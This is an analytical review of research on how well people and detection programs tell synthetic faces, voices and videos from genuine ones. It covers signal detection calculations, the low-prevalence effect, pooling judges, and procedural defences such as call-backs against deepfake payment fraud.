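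The results for text show that calling a story "fake news" helps politicians, but they reveal little about synthetic media, because people can write false stories without AI. Only one of the four tests here supports the liar's dividend as Chesney and Citron described it, in which a liar avoids the consequences of a genuine recording by calling it fake. All four predate the cheap voice clones and video generators of the past few years, and no study used audio alone. People who believe that any recording can be faked might now find a denial more credible than participants did in 2022. Ternovski and colleagues' results make that plausible, but they did not test denials.

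In a study of 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared an appeal to uncertainty, in which a politician calls a story misinformation, with a plain denial and an apology. Claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising. A plain denial earned 0.05 more than apologising, which was not significant, and the two kinds of denial did not differ reliably (p = 0.17). The study therefore does not establish that liars gain more by calling a story fake than by simply denying it. Plain denials may work better than they used to, but the study could not test that.

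The lies also raised support more reliably than they lowered belief in the story. Three of the studies found no significant effect on belief. In the fifth, which used a more precise question, 44% of those who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 36% and 35% in the two groups that saw a denial. Some people may have rewarded the politician for fighting back even though they knew the remark was real.

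Participants who read a single denial trusted the media no less than those who saw no response, although trust was already low, at between 23% and 33%. This is another reason to treat the two problems separately. General suspicion may make lying easier, but a successful lie about one story does not seem to cause general suspicion, at least after one exposure. In one study, a fact-check that contradicted the politician eliminated the politician's small gain from the denial (0.08 standard deviations).

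The studies may overstate the effect because participants saw the denial immediately after the scandal, when in practice it might take days to arrive. They may also understate it because the politicians had left office and the remarks were old, so few people had strong loyalties at stake. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two survey experiments with 5,724 Americans, in which people were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence. A measure such as c, which averages over all the recordings a person judges, would miss this selective disbelief.

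### Denials and honest mistakes outside the laboratory

A false claim that a genuine recording is fake can fail to persuade people. In a recording leaked in 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two others spoke disparagingly about the country's 2018 revolution. Ardol replied on X that opponents had generated it with AI, and argued that anyone could now imitate a voice, even a dead person's. Investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of his denial and 1.9% accepted it.

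Many commenters gave good reasons, saying that the speakers made inside jokes, used local slang and talked over one another, which AI could not do convincingly at the time. That argument is weaker now than in 2023, so more people might believe the same denial today. Others pointed to Ardol's reputation.

The comparison with a real voice clone suggests that much of the distrust came from the poster's reputation. In March 2024, an Israeli presenter posted an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief appeared to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 popular comments, 82.1% expressed distrust. But only about a tenth of the reasons that Mohamed identified in them concerned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's motives. Some commenters accepted the recording as genuine and defended what the general appeared to say. Distrustful commenters rejected the poster in both cases and happened to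 be right each time. Popular comments also come from people who care enough to write, so they are weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

Doubt about genuine footage has had serious effects. Schiff and colleagues recall that a claim that a video of Gabon's president was a deepfake helped to prompt an attempted coup. The video was meant to show that he was in good health. Ternovski and colleagues report that in January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake. Trump had posted it himself, so he gained nothing from the doubt.

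In court, falsely claiming that a recording is fake can help a defendant even if no one believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that the audio is a clone. The commander can make this claim with almost no effort, but the prosecution may need time and expert testimony to show that the recording is genuine.

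Officials also reject genuine recordings in good faith. Ternovski and colleagues describe how police in 2021 accused a Pennsylvania woman of making a deepfake video of high school cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation. When asked how the police had reached their conclusion, the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

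## What happens when fakes are rare?

Most experiments on synthetic faces and voices present about as many synthetic items as genuine ones, and in many of them participants are told this. Participants also know they are supposed to look for fakes. Outside the laboratory, nearly every voice on the phone belongs to a real person, and nobody tells listeners to look for fakes. People usually judge differently when fakes are rare, but even if they judged exactly as they did in the experiment, their suspicions would be less likely to be right.

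### How much a flag is worth

Suppose a person flags every item that they think is synthetic. Call the base rate p, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. Of all the items, a share p × H are synthetic and flagged, and a share (1 − p) × F are genuine and flagged. The share of flagged items that really are synthetic is therefore:

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) use this formula, Bayes' theorem, in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* to work out when a viewer's judgement adds anything to what the viewer already believed.

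The listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* had a hit rate of 71.2% and a false alarm rate of 35.9%. If half of the clips are synthetic, about 66% of the clips they flag are synthetic. If one clip in a hundred is synthetic, then out of 10,000 clips they flag 71 of the 100 synthetic ones and 3,554 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so only 2% of the clips they flag are synthetic.

| Base rate | Flagged clips that are synthetic | Unflagged clips that are synthetic |
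|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 31% |
| 10% | 18% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a clip is synthetic by H/F, which for these listeners is 0.712/0.359, or about 2. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 2 to 99. For someone who is guessing, H equals F, so their flag leaves the odds unchanged.

The problem barely shows in overall accuracy, which falls only from 68% when half the clips are fake to 64% when one in a hundred is. In the second case, a person who called every clip genuine would be right 99% of the time. If the judgements are independent, a listener with these error rates who hears five genuine clips has an 89% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

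The relevant base rate depends on the situation. An urgent request for money from an unknown number is more likely to be synthetic than a call from the dentist. If one such request in ten used a cloned voice, listeners who flagged a call as fake would be right 18% of the time. If one in a hundred did, listeners who still caught 71.2% of the fakes would need a false alarm rate of only 0.7% for half their flags to be right. That requires a d′ of about 3.0, compared with their actual 0.92.

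### Where the threshold should be

A person who knows that fakes are rare should demand stronger evidence before flagging one. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold exactly.

At any point on the evidence line, the height of the synthetic hump divided by the height of the genuine hump is how many times more likely a synthetic item is to produce that evidence than a genuine one. A point at distance c from the halfway mark lies c − d′/2 from the middle of the synthetic hump and c + d′/2 from the middle of the genuine one. The height of a bell curve at distance x from its middle is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so the ratio is e^(d′c).

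Flagging is worthwhile when this ratio exceeds a value β:

β = (odds that an item is genuine) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Setting e^(d′c) equal to β and solving for c gives the best threshold:

c* = ln(β) / d′

If one clip in a hundred is fake and misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 99. For a d′ of 0.92, c* is ln β/d′ = 4.595/0.92, or about 5. A listener using that threshold would catch around three in every million synthetic clips, so the best policy is to flag almost nothing. If d′ were 3, c* would be about 1.5. The listener would then catch nearly half of the fakes, and about four in five of the clips they flagged would be fake.

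The figure of three in a million should not be taken literally, because it depends on the far tails of two perfect bell curves, and real sets of fakes include a few with glaring flaws. In practice, a c* of 5 means flagging only unmistakable fakes.

If a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, this offsets the rarity of fakes, so β is 0.99 and c* is back at about 0. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 100, the total harm across the 10,000 clips is 10,000 when a listener flags nothing and 9,900 when they flag everything. An unbiased listener with a d′ of 0.92 reduces it to about 6,400, so their flags are worth raising even though only 2% of them are right.

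The harm a false alarm does depends on what the flag leads to. Calling a relative back takes two minutes, whereas publicly calling a genuine recording fake can ruin someone. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* cites a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a synthetic chief financial officer. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a check, c* is about −5, and the best policy is to check every request, however genuine it sounds.

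### People miss targets that are rare

People raise their thresholds for reporting a target when targets are rare. Psychologists have studied this mainly in visual search, where a person looks for a target among other objects. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found this low-prevalence effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

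*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's response criterion, c, was 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large shift towards answering that there was no target. Sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

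The shift was larger when people were told after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Attention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to people's thoughts drifting away from the search.

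A higher threshold is the right response to rarity if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. It does harm when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a tumour or a weapon, and people don't seem to correct for this fully. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when targets differed in both reward and frequency, frequency had the stronger effect on people's searches, although unequal rewards did help them find the rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts at a remedy. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also produced more false alarms.

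Checking identity documents is closer to the problem of detecting synthetic faces. In an experiment in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when one pair in ten was. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) tested security staff with fake IDs and found that professional experience does not remove the effect.

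### Tests with deepfakes

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva tested the effect directly with synthetic video in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*. About 180 people in each condition judged silent 12-second clips of single faces and got feedback after every answer. The deepfakes came from a 2019 collection, and the researchers had removed both the worst and the undetectable ones.

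| Share of deepfakes | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 | 72% |
| 20% | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | +0.48 | 46% |

The last column follows from the formula above. The fall in d′ could be due to chance, so rarity moved the threshold and left perception much as it was. The threshold did not move far enough to maximise accuracy. With a d′ of 1.19 and four genuine videos for every fake, c* is 1.16 if both kinds of error count equally. Participants got about 78% right, while answering "real" every time would have scored 80% and using the best threshold about 83%.

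Other features of ordinary browsing also reduced detection, but by lowering sensitivity (d′). Hits fell to between 65% and 67% when people saw only two seconds of each video, counted digits at the same time, or watched heavily compressed clips. Compression lowered d′ the most, with a false alarm rate of 40%. (The appendix gives a d′ of 4.57 for that condition, evidently by mistake, since the rates imply about 0.67.) Josephs and colleagues expect the effects to add up when someone scrolls past a rare fake on a bad connection, but they tested each condition separately.

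An experiment that gave no feedback until the end found the opposite shift. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 1,006 people each judged 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated. They weren't told the proportion. People who saw few fabrications called speeches fake more often than people who saw many, by 5.8 percentage points for fabricated speeches and 7.2 for genuine ones. The researchers suggest that people don't expect most speeches to be fake, so those who saw 16 fabrications held back from calling that many fake.

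Feedback may explain much of the difference from the video experiment. Caruso and colleagues describe a known effect, prevalence-induced concept change, in which people who sort items without feedback count more borderline cases as members of a category once clear members become rare. They also cite a face-matching study in which people missed more mismatches when these were rare, but only if they received feedback. People seldom learn which voices on their phone calls were synthetic, so the low-prevalence effect measured in the laboratory may overstate how much experience of rarity changes their threshold. Neither deepfake experiment tested a base rate below 20%, and none of the experiments discussed so far varied the share of synthetic portraits. The evidence on rates as low as one in a hundred comes from other kinds of search.

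### Before anyone is suspicious

All of these participants were looking for something. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain why people are poor at spotting lies, suggests that people normally don't consider whether a message is deceptive until an odd detail or a warning raises the possibility. This default works well because most messages are honest, but it fails in the rare case where missing a fake would be ruinous. It is close to flagging almost nothing, which is the best policy when c* is 5.

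Ivory and colleagues apply the theory to synthetic faces and voices, and expect a bias towards "real", especially when people have no cue or incentive to question what they see. An experimenter who asks "real or synthetic?" gives them that cue. Experiments therefore measure c in people who no longer assume by default that a face or voice is real, and the result may be a poor guide to the bias of someone answering the phone.

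The fifth experiment in the study of political speeches gave 200 people ten speeches each and asked only what came to mind. They voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the genuine ones. For audio alone, the figures were 13.0% and 8.6%. That gives a d′ of 1.10 for video and 0.24 for audio, with a c of about 1.0 and 1.2. People asked directly about the same kinds of fabrication got 74% right with video and 65% with audio, which implies a d′ of about 1.3 and 0.8 if they had no bias. Without a prompt, viewers still distinguished deepfake videos from genuine ones fairly well but voiced suspicion less often, while listeners hardly distinguished synthetic speech from genuine speech. Some participants may have had doubts that they did not write down.

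One obvious fake, a video in which a man's face and glasses visibly transform, did draw unprompted suspicion in 86.5% of responses. People who saw it first then became 6.3 points more suspicious of genuine speeches and 7.4 points more suspicious of fabricated ones, though the second increase narrowly missed significance. Seeing it seems to have lowered their threshold for suspicion more than it improved their ability to tell real from fake.

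People who haven't been warned about fakes may not notice a highly polished one. Lewis and colleagues showed British participants five clips of Tom Cruise. For one group, the fourth clip was a deepfake made by a visual effects artist. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 32.9% of that group said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine clips. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so a small effect is possible.

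A third group was told in advance that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake, and 21.6% of them picked out that clip and no other. This is close to the 20% expected from guessing because nearly half of the group chose more than one clip, which counted as wrong. Among those who chose exactly one, about 40% chose correctly. The warning made people look for fakes and helped some of them find the deepfake, but many others marked genuine videos as fake.

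Two other studies asked about authenticity only after people had watched the videos. Participants in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) watched two videos, then heard about deepfakes and guessed whether each video was one. They were 51% accurate, compared with 66% in an earlier experiment that used clips from the same collection and told people what to look for. The gap is only suggestive, because the participants differed and those in the 2022 study answered from memory.

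In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed each of 365 Americans one version of a seven-minute lesson about viruses and then asked whether someone had digitally altered it. Of those who saw the genuine recording, 14% said yes, compared with 32% when only the voice was synthetic, 42% when only the face was, and 54% when both were. More than a third of those who heard the synthetic voice with the genuine face said they didn't know. The study used a single lesson, and the synthetic versions date from 2023.

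The triggers that end the default can be unrelated to AI. In another experiment, Wegmann and colleagues delayed the sound of the genuine lesson by one second, and 41% of viewers correctly said that someone had altered it, while 10% said so of the untouched version. A slow connection can cause the same delay in a video call between real people.

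## Do detection tools and second opinions help?

A person who doubts that a face or voice is real can ask someone else or run the file through a detection program. Either helps only if it provides evidence the person lacks and the person can tell when to believe it.

### How much a second judge can add

Suppose a listener and a program both assess a clip, and their errors are unrelated: a genuine clip that happens to sound artificial to the listener is no more likely than any other to mislead the program. The best way to combine them is to multiply each one's reading of the evidence by its d′ and add the results. The total is on average d₁² + d₂² higher for synthetic clips than for genuine ones, and its standard deviation is √(d₁² + d₂²). Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the combined sensitivity:

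d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Two listeners who each had a d′ of 0.92, like the players in the 2026 listening game, would together reach 1.30, which would raise accuracy from 68% to 74%. The program that ran alongside Müller and Choong's game got 94.5% of clips right, which for an unbiased judge means a d′ of 2 × z(94.5%), or 3.2. Adding one such listener to the program would raise its d′ to √(0.92² + 3.2²) = 3.33, or about 95% correct.

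The listener therefore adds less than one percentage point, and only if the program's judgement is given three and a half times the weight of the listener's. Simpler ways of combining the two do worse than the program alone. The table is calculated for equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, a listener and program whose errors are unrelated, and a program that is equally likely to misjudge a real clip and a synthetic one.

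| Rule | Hits | False alarms | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 94.5% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Best weighting of both | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| A second listener settles disagreements | 89% | 15% | 87% |
| Flag a clip only if both flag it | 67% | 2% | 83% |
| Flag a clip if either flags it | 98% | 39% | 80% |
| Listener has the last word | 71% | 36% | 68% |

Requiring two flags can still make sense when fakes are rare. If one clip in a hundred is synthetic, 15% of the clips that the program flags are synthetic, compared with 26% of those that both flag. However, requiring both flags misses a third of the synthetic clips.

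The listener and the program would disagree about a third of the clips, and the program would be right in nine out of ten of those cases. A listener who overruled it at random in a third of the disagreements would lower accuracy from 94.5% to about 86%. Something like this happens when people match faces. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which people working with a simulated face recognition system did worse than the system alone. They overturned correct answers and failed to correct mistakes.

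### When the program meets an unfamiliar generator

This assumes that the program is as good as its test score. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Warning* with synthetic English and Mandarin speech. Programs trained on the same voices and speech generator as the test clips separated synthetic from genuine clips perfectly. Programs trained on other collections had an area under the ROC curve of 25%, so they usually rated a genuine clip as more artificial than a synthetic one. Individual listeners had an area of 74%.

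An area of 25% corresponds to a d′ of −0.94. The formula squares that value, so in theory even this program is useful, because someone who knew its verdicts were backwards could reverse them. Someone who trusted it as though its d′ were 3.2 would have a combined d′ of about −0.65 and get 37% of clips right, compared with 68% by ear alone.

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal within one project. On still images, a neural network classified 97% of StyleGAN2 faces and 97% of photographs correctly, while 2,203 students got 49% right overall. On 10-second videos, 1,901 students got 63% right, while two programs that had not been trained on the collection the clips came from got 49% (FaceForensics) and 39%.

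FaceForensics caught 83% of the deepfake videos but also flagged 86% of the real ones. Its d′ was about −0.13, slightly worse than chance, and its c was about −1.0, a strong bias towards answering "fake". Because 63% of its scores lay in the top tenth of the scale, a user could not have told from its confidence that its judgments were unreliable.

FaceForensics dates from 2019, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current programs. The program in Müller and Choong's game is newer, and it was more than 99% accurate on four of the ten families of speech generator. It caught only 84% of clips from autoregressive systems and 85% of those from diffusion systems. Even these figures may be too high, because its makers trained it partly on public data and most of the test clips came from public collections. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, also cite severe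 drops in performance when detectors trained on laboratory collections are tested on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. Users usually don't know which generator made a file, so they can't know which accuracy figure applies.

People help a detection program most when the two fail on different items, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Deepfake detection* (2020), two programs trained on other collections did poorly on the videos that people found easiest to spot. Müller and Choong also expect people and programs to complement each other, but their figures are mixed. Audio from autoregressive systems was the hardest for the program to detect and the second hardest for listeners.

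### Advice that is wrong half the time

Pearson and colleagues tested how people use advice about whether a face is real when some of that advice is wrong. Each of 295 participants judged 80 of Nightingale and Farid's faces, 40 synthetic and 40 genuine. A card next to each face gave a prediction. Some participants were led to think the predictions came from AI, and others that they came from a person. The researchers had made up the predictions, which were right for half of the synthetic faces and half of the genuine ones.

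On average, participants agreed with the card's advice on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. They classified 66% of the faces correctly. Whether the advice was attributed to AI or a person made no significant difference. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the advice strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who ignored the cards and got 66% of faces right would agree with 66% of the correct predictions and 34% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 32 points. Participants agreed with 76% and 43%, a gap of 33 points. They seem to have told good advice from bad only as well as they could tell real faces from synthetic ones. The cards made them about 10 points more likely to give the printed answer, which helped on half the faces and hurt on the other half.

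The signal detection results need the same correction. Pearson and colleagues report a d′ of 0.90 and a c of −0.28, and interpret them as an ability to tell genuine faces from synthetic ones and a bias towards answering "real". But they counted a correct answer as a hit when the guidance was right, and an incorrect answer as a false alarm when the guidance was wrong. Both are cases of following the card. The average rates give:

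d′ = z(75.8%) − z(43.3%) = 0.698 − (−0.170) = 0.87

c = −½ (0.698 − 0.170) = −0.26

These are almost the published values, so the reported d′ measures how well people told right advice from wrong, and the reported c measures their tendency to follow advice. Anyone who ignored the cards would have a c of exactly 0, however often they answered "real". The correction also explains why participants who said they had not used the guidance had a c 0.26 higher than those who said they always had. They followed the cards less, which Pearson and colleagues misinterpret as calling fewer faces real.

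People with fewer misgivings about AI were also somewhat worse at telling its good advice from its bad. Participants completed a questionnaire with separate scales for positive and negative views of AI. For each point more favourable to AI on the five-point negative scale, d′ was 0.15 lower, or 0.19 lower among people who thought the advice came from AI. The larger figure amounts to three or four percentage points of accuracy. Attitudes to AI had no significant effect on c, participants' overall tendency to follow the advice. The effect on d′ was not significant among people who thought the advice came from a person, but that alone does not show that the two groups differ.

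Two features of the design limit what the study can show about real tools. No group judged the faces without advice, so whether the cards helped or hurt can only be inferred by comparison with earlier data. The study also used only faces that 64% to 84% of earlier participants had classified correctly, which excluded nearly all the White synthetic faces and left one among the 40. Most people misjudge White synthetic faces, so good advice would help most with them.

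### Advice or an independent vote

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment with a real program. Across two online studies, 15,016 people judged genuine videos and deepfakes. In one study, participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of the program that had won a deepfake detection contest, and could then change their answer. People and the program were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, and people who saw the program's verdict were more accurate than either alone. When the program was wrong, seeing its verdict often made people less accurate.

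*Diverse Misinformation* gives the accuracy as 66% for people, 65% for the program and 73% for people with its help. The 65% appears to be misleading, because it matches the program's estimated accuracy on separate test data from the contest. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond AI advice* that the program was right 78% of the time on the 54 videos in the single-clip experiment. By that figure, people with the program's help did worse than the program would have done alone.

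Berger and colleagues reanalysed Groh and colleagues' data and nine other datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and hotel reviews, to find out whether a program should advise a person or vote independently. In the independent method, a person and the program judge each case separately, and a second person decides when the two disagree. This beat giving people the program's advice in all ten datasets. The improvement for deepfakes was 4.6 percentage points, though 42% of the videos needed the second person. The people who were worst at spotting deepfakes gained 8.4 points, while the best third gained less than one, which could be chance.

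To explain the result, Berger and colleagues treat judging advice as a detection task. Across the ten sets, people who disagreed with the program switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63, meaning that people could hardly tell good advice from bad and mostly kept their first answer. This is consistent with Pearson and colleagues' finding that people lean towards advice, because Berger and colleagues count only cases where the person had first disagreed. People can ignore most contrary advice and still agree with the cards more often than someone who never reads them.

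An independent vote is better than badly used advice, but it isn't always better than the program alone. If errors are unrelated, the tiebreaker rule beats the program only when the square of a person's odds of being right exceeds the program's odds. Someone who is right 66% of the time has odds of 1.94 to 1, and 1.94² is about 3.8, so two such people can improve on a program that is up to 79% accurate. The contest winner, at 78%, was just under that limit. Above it, when the two people outvote the program, the program is usually right.

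Related tests give little reason to expect more from combining people with AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI models scored about 19 points higher than people on a mix of tasks that included spotting deception, and the best way of combining the two scored 0.4 points higher than the models alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites a review in which combinations were more likely to help when people alone did better than the AI. With synthetic media, people mainly have that advantage when a detection program is given unfamiliar material, and the person using it often can't recognise those cases.

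### Pooling many people's answers

With no reliable program at hand, one could ask several people. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the readings of n equally good judges multiplies d′ by √n. If part of the error is common to all of them, the combined sensitivity is:

d′ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here ρ is the share of the variance in the judges' readings that they have in common, for items of the same kind. Averaging removes only the variance they don't share, so adding judges can never take the group beyond d′/√ρ. The table gives the percentage correct for unbiased groups of listeners with a d′ of 0.92, and for groups with the d′ of −0.49 that Miller and colleagues found for White StyleGAN2 faces.

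| Judges | d′ of 0.92, unrelated errors | d′ of 0.92, half the error shared | d′ of −0.49, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 40% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% | 34% |
| 8 | 90% | 73% | 24% |
| 100 | over 99% | 74% | 1% |

The last column shows why pooling judgments can't correct a mistaken cue that everyone shares. If most people take good proportions as a sign of a real person, most new judges will make the same mistake, and the group will become more certain of the wrong answer.

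Studies disagree on whether pooling people's judgements of faces improves accuracy. Gray and colleagues note that Kramer and Cartledge found it did, while Dunn and colleagues found no improvement for typical observers. Dolan reports that in Dunn and colleagues' simulation, combining the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy significantly, but combining the controls' answers did not.

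The formula alone predicts that difference. The controls' 50.7% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.04, and eight such people with unrelated errors would reach only 52%. Eight super-recognisers, each with a d′ of 0.37, could reach 70%. Pooling multiplies individuals' existing sensitivity, so if Kramer and Cartledge's participants started further above chance on the faces they saw, their gains are compatible with Dunn and colleagues' null result.

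Pooling listeners' answers has produced large gains with voices. When Mai and colleagues averaged listeners' confidence-weighted answers to each clip, the area under the ROC curve rose from 74% to 96%, which is roughly a rise in d′ from 0.90 to 2.4. Seven listeners with unrelated errors would do as well, and each clip had at least 14 on average, so a modest part of the error was probably shared. However, the speech generator was already dated in 2023. Pooling would achieve much less when individual d′ is close to 0.1, as it was for Lavan and colleagues' clones. Even with unrelated errors, it would take more than 500 listeners to reach a d′ of 2.4.

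Soprano and colleagues had ten paid workers judge each of 96 videos from two collections. Three quarters of the videos had altered sound, pictures or both. The workers rarely called a genuine video manipulated but missed many of the manipulated ones. Combining the ten answers tended to catch more manipulations but sometimes produced more false alarms, and it could not detect those that most workers had missed. In a pilot with eight videos per person, longer sessions were associated with more missed manipulations, so the researchers cut the number to four.

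A genuine recording for comparison may help as much as a second listener. Mai and colleagues' participants got 70% right with single clips and 86% when they heard a synthetic and a genuine version of the same sentence in the same voice. That is a rise in d′ from 1.07 to 1.50, almost exactly what a second independent listener would add. Few people have a genuine recording of the same words a caller is saying, but a voicemail from the person the caller claims to be would at least let them compare the voices.

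## Can oversight rely on people spotting fakes?

Banks, companies, newsrooms and courts all have procedures in which someone has to accept or reject a face or a voice. Poor detection does more damage where mistakes have worse consequences and less other evidence is available.

### Four places where a person is the check

| Setting | If a fake gets through | If someone rejects a genuine item |
|---|---|---|
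| Remote identity check | A fraudster opens or takes over an account in another name | A real customer loses access to a bank account, a job or a benefit |
| Payment approved by phone or video call | The company loses the money, often for good | The payment is late and the caller is annoyed |
| Newsroom verifying a clip | The newsroom reports something that never happened | The public doesn't see real evidence, and the people in it can deny it |
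| Court authenticating a recording | The court may convict an innocent person | A guilty person may go free, or a victim may lose the only proof |

To open an account online, a customer typically photographs an identity document and films their own face. Software compares the two, looks for signs of a replayed or generated video, and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Those cases probably include a higher share of fakes than applications in general, but nobody outside the companies involved knows what that share is. The companies that sell these checks publish counts of attacks, which leave out attacks their software missed.

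Many companies require a second person's approval for large payments and a call to a known number before the first payment to a new account. Fraud statistics include only victims who noticed the fraud, so they don't show what share of payment requests use a synthetic voice or face. The share of clips received by newsrooms that are synthetic is just as uncertain. Verification staff usually look for the earliest copy of a clip, contact whoever filmed it, and compare the buildings and weather with the claimed place and time. A clip can fail these checks even if every face in it looks real.

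Courts have the best figures, though these count challenges rather than fakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a January 2026 survey of federal judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Of the 931 judges who replied (a 45% response rate), 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen this happen once.

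Such a count can miss cases like one that a judge mentioned in the survey. A confidential informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, but Brinsa found no sign that a forensic examination had detected the fabrication.

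### The $25 million video call

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It asked for a confidential transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. The fraudsters then held a video call showing synthetic versions of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, they had built the figures from public footage, and the figures gave orders without holding a real conversation. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

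The employee was right to doubt the request at first, and did so because of the nature of the request. The faces and voices on the call then removed that doubt. Seeing several familiar people may have felt like getting several independent confirmations, but they all came from the same fraudsters.

The employee would have stopped the fraud by contacting head office before paying, using a number or address from the company's directory rather than one from the message. A second approver would have helped only by making a separate check, since anyone who joined the same call would have seen the same fakes.

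If such a check takes ten minutes of an employee's time, it might cost $17. At that price, checking every request for $25 million is worthwhile if more than about one in 1.5 million is fraudulent, assuming that the check always works and that the company would recover nothing. Checking every request also means that employees don't have to decide which callers look suspicious.

### Trained reviewers and detection programs

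Dawel and Gray favour having trained people work alongside algorithms, which often give results without explanations and may fail on new material. In the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, Gray suggests that super-recognisers with brief training could help verify identities online.

The evidence shows that training helps people spot StyleGAN faces, at least for a while, but trained people still raise many false alarms. If one applicant in a hundred used a synthetic face, a reviewer who performed like Gray and colleagues' trained super-recognisers would wrongly flag about 56 genuine applicants for each fraudster caught. For Dawel and colleagues' trainees, it would be about 25. That might be acceptable if a flag leads to a short video interview, but a flag would be a poor reason to refuse someone an account.

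Detection programs can do much better on familiar material. The same calculation gives about six false alarms per fake at the 94.5% accuracy of the speech detector in Müller and Choong's listening game. But some programs have done worse than guessing on unfamiliar material. Adding a reviewer solves this only if the reviewer can tell when the program is wrong, and the experiments on advice found little sign that people can.

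At a meeting of federal rulemakers in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that humans cannot distinguish recent models' output from authentic media. Brinsa, who reports both remarks, notes that the two work on labelling and watermarking, and calls their warning a prediction rather than a proof. Experiments with older generators don't settle whether detection will remain possible either, because results varied so much from one generator to the next.

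### Checks that don't depend on perception

Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, recommend several layers of defence, because generators improve and compression alters the traces that detectors rely on. One layer is to check where a file came from rather than whether it looks fake.

A call-back works on that principle. The employee hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number the company already holds. Even a perfect imitation then fails unless the fraudster also controls that phone line. Criminals sometimes take over phone numbers and email accounts, so a large payment may need confirmation through two separate channels. The greater danger is that an employee will skip the check when a supposed superior demands speed or secrecy. Requiring the check for every large payment, including those the chief executive requests, makes that pressure easier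 to resist.

A code word does the same job within a family or a small team. In December 2024 the FBI advised people to agree on a secret word or phrase with their relatives. A code word doesn't help with strangers, and even within a family, a frightened parent may forget to ask for it or a thief may find it in the family's messages.

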